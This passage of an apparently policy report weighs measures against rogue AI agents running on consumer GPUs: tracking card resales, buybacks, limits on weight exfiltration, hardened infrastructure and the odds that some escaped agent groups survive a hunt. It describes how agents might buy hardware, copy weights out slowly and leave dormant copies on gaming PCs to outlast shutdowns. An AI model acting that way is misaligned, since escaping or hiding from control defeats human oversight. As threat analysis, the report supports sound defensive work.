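A record of each resale would be easier to build than a full register. If owners resold a tenth of the 5 to 10 million large cards each year, there would be 500,000 to 1 million resales to report. Investigators who had seized a card could use the records to trace its buyer. The records would rarely identify a rogue agent in advance, because one ordinary-looking purchase among as many as a million is poor evidence. Private sellers would also have little reason to file reports.

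Limits on bulk purchases would mostly affect stockpilers. Scher and colleagues want governments to make a reasonable effort to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, which is a little over two RTX 5090s. IAPS wants exporters to check their customers more carefully. These measures could make it harder for an agent to acquire the dozens of cards that a frontier-size model needs, but they would do almost nothing to hinder an agent that needs only one card.

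Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, is more concerned about small buyers. He argues that chips spread among many small owners are harder to track than chips in a few large data centers, so governments should limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to use cloud services. This suits the problem of rogue agents better, because a cloud company can close an account. But Barnett proposes it for AI chips, and applying it to gaming cards would mean ending most retail sales and having people stream their games.

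### Buying cards back

Scher and colleagues propose paying owners to give up AI chips or move them to monitored facilities, perhaps with subsidized electricity. They would also buy broken chips at a lower price to keep anyone from repairing them. A government could make a similar offer for gaming cards. The table uses the report's earlier counts, the current price of a new RTX 5090, and an assumed $1,000 for each older card.

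| Cards | Number | Price each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 GB | 4–7 million | $1,000 | $4–7 billion |
| 32 GB | 0.9–1.6 million | $5,000 | $4.5–8 billion |
| Both | 4.9–8.6 million | | $8.5–15 billion |

The $1,000 figure is the weakest part of the estimate, because the memory shortage has made graphics card prices unstable. An owner who wanted an equally good replacement might demand the price of a new card. At $5,000 each, 5 to 10 million cards would cost $25 billion to $50 billion. The $5,000 price is consistent with IAPS's finding that high-end consumer cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-center GPUs, since a tenth of a Rubin chip's price is $5,500.

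Many people wouldn't sell their GPUs to a buyback program. Someone who edits video for a living, or who bought a 24 GB card to run AI, would value the card at more than its market price. Others would distrust the program, hold out for a better offer, or forget that they owned a card, and some would live in countries without a program. A rogue agent wouldn't sell its own cards. The US government could force sales if it paid fair compensation, but it would first have to know who had the cards.

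A voluntary program would still help, because it would attract people who no longer needed their cards, and those are the cards most likely to reach the second-hand market. A standing offer would also set a minimum price. If it raised the price of an old card from $1,000 to $2,000, an agent earning $200 a week would need ten weeks of income instead of five to buy one.

Buying 80% of the large cards would reduce the maximum number of copies by about as much as updating 80% of them. But unless controls on new cards came first, the benefit would disappear quickly, because shops would keep selling RTX 5090s and people who sold an old card could spend the money on a new one.

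### Keeping model weights from escaping

An AI agent can't run on consumer GPUs without the model's weights, so governments could focus on keeping the weights of powerful models inside the data centers that run them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats this as a partial alternative to an international agreement. If export controls preserved the American lead and very strong security protected the weights, the United States could manage the most advanced AI through its own laws, at least for a while.

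One of the methods it describes is to let a group of chips exchange data quickly among themselves while strictly limiting what they can send outside. The purpose is to prevent secret training across several data centers, but the limit would also slow the theft of weights. Barnett gives the size of the top open models as about 1 terabyte. Over a connection limited to 1 million bits per second, copying that much would take

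8 trillion bits ÷ 1 million bits per second = 8 million seconds ≈ 93 days

The same connection could carry about 30,000 tokens of ordinary text per second, at four bytes each. Compressing the weights would shorten the 93 days, so the limit would mainly give the company more time to notice.

Barnett is pessimistic about what happens if security fails, because developers make many copies of a model on different chips during training, and nobody knows how to prove that all of them are gone. A developer could also remove the weights itself more easily than an outsider could. One successful theft could be enough to defeat it, so weight security has to meet a strict standard too. But only a limited number of companies with professional security staff would have to meet that standard, whereas controls on old cards would involve millions of households.

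Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using model weights that have already been published. Barnett considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, and thinks preventing such a model from being trained is much easier than controlling who runs it afterward.

Governments could prohibit companies from publishing models that can survive on their own. The best open-weight models come from China, so a purely American ban would not cover the most important publishers. It would also take useful models away from researchers and small companies, and officials would need a reliable test for which models were too dangerous.

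### Defenses and law enforcement

Other measures would make an escaped agent less harmful. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends hardening infrastructure, for example by requiring cryptographic authorization in the hardware of autonomous machines and giving people a physical way to shut down energy systems quickly. He also wants backup supplies of food, medicine and power, so an emergency shutdown would do less damage. He considers this politically easier than slowing AI development, and companies could start immediately.

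If defenses were good enough, it would matter much less where an AI agent got its hardware. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that if people could reliably stop a superintelligent AI from doing harm, even openly published models would no longer threaten human survival. Scher and colleagues doubt that defenses can become that good. They say some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may always require far fewer resources than the defense against them. In other areas, such as computer security, defenders might eventually win, but attackers could have capable AI before everyone had fixed their systems.

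Police may not be able to deter a rogue AI with the threat of punishment, so *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) recommends monitoring, dedicated teams and resources set aside before an incident. The law could still deter people from knowingly helping a rogue AI, which would be useful because an AI without a body depends on people for physical work.

### How much a few surviving agents would matter

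Optimists expect governments to shut rogue agents out of most of the world's GPUs. The agents would then fall further behind as companies built new data centers, and the more the agents did, the easier they would be to find. Aarne and Petrie make a related argument about AI in general: people with the most computing power will continue to have the most capable AI, and they can use it to defend against weaker systems.

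Pessimists reply that agents don't need many GPUs to survive. Barnett thinks it could be "extraordinarily difficult" to shut down a dangerous AI system that can copy itself and find new machines. He cites a RAND report that considers setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere or shutting down the global internet, and he thinks even those measures might fail.

A simple calculation shows why removing the last agents is so hard. Suppose that there are N separate groups of agents and that the authorities find each one with probability q, independently of the others. Then

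chance that at least one group survives = 1 − q^N

If there were 100 groups and the authorities had a 95% chance of finding each, five would survive on average, and there would be a 99.4% chance that at least one did. To have a 95% chance of finding all 100, the authorities would need a 99.95% chance of finding each. If five survived and their number doubled every six months, there would be 100 again in a little over two years.

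The assumption of independence may be too pessimistic. A seized computer could contain clues to the others, and copies of the same model would probably make similar mistakes. The calculation also assumes that agents can survive at all. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged that AI systems could not yet operate alone long enough to cause a loss of control, and that they had shown an ability to persist only in certain laboratory settings. The later self-replication tests are evidence that small models can copy themselves, but not that they can survive for years while people hunt for them.

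Both sides can be right, because agents could lose access to 99% of GPUs and still survive on the rest. Their real disagreement is about how much harm the survivors could do. Barnett accepts that some self-copying systems might spread widely without being able to cause a large-scale disaster. A few agents that could only commit fraud would be a lasting problem for the police, much like computer viruses, but even a few that could help someone make a pandemic virus would be intolerable, however small their share of the world's computing power.

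Gruetzemacher proposes containing a rogue AI first and eliminating it later. He thinks it is acceptable for the AI to survive the first stage if it can no longer operate freely. But he warns that it could leave inactive copies on many devices and start again once the emergency measures ended. Governments couldn't cut off networks or electricity for long because doing so harms people who depend on them, so an inactive copy on a gaming PC could outlast the shutdown.
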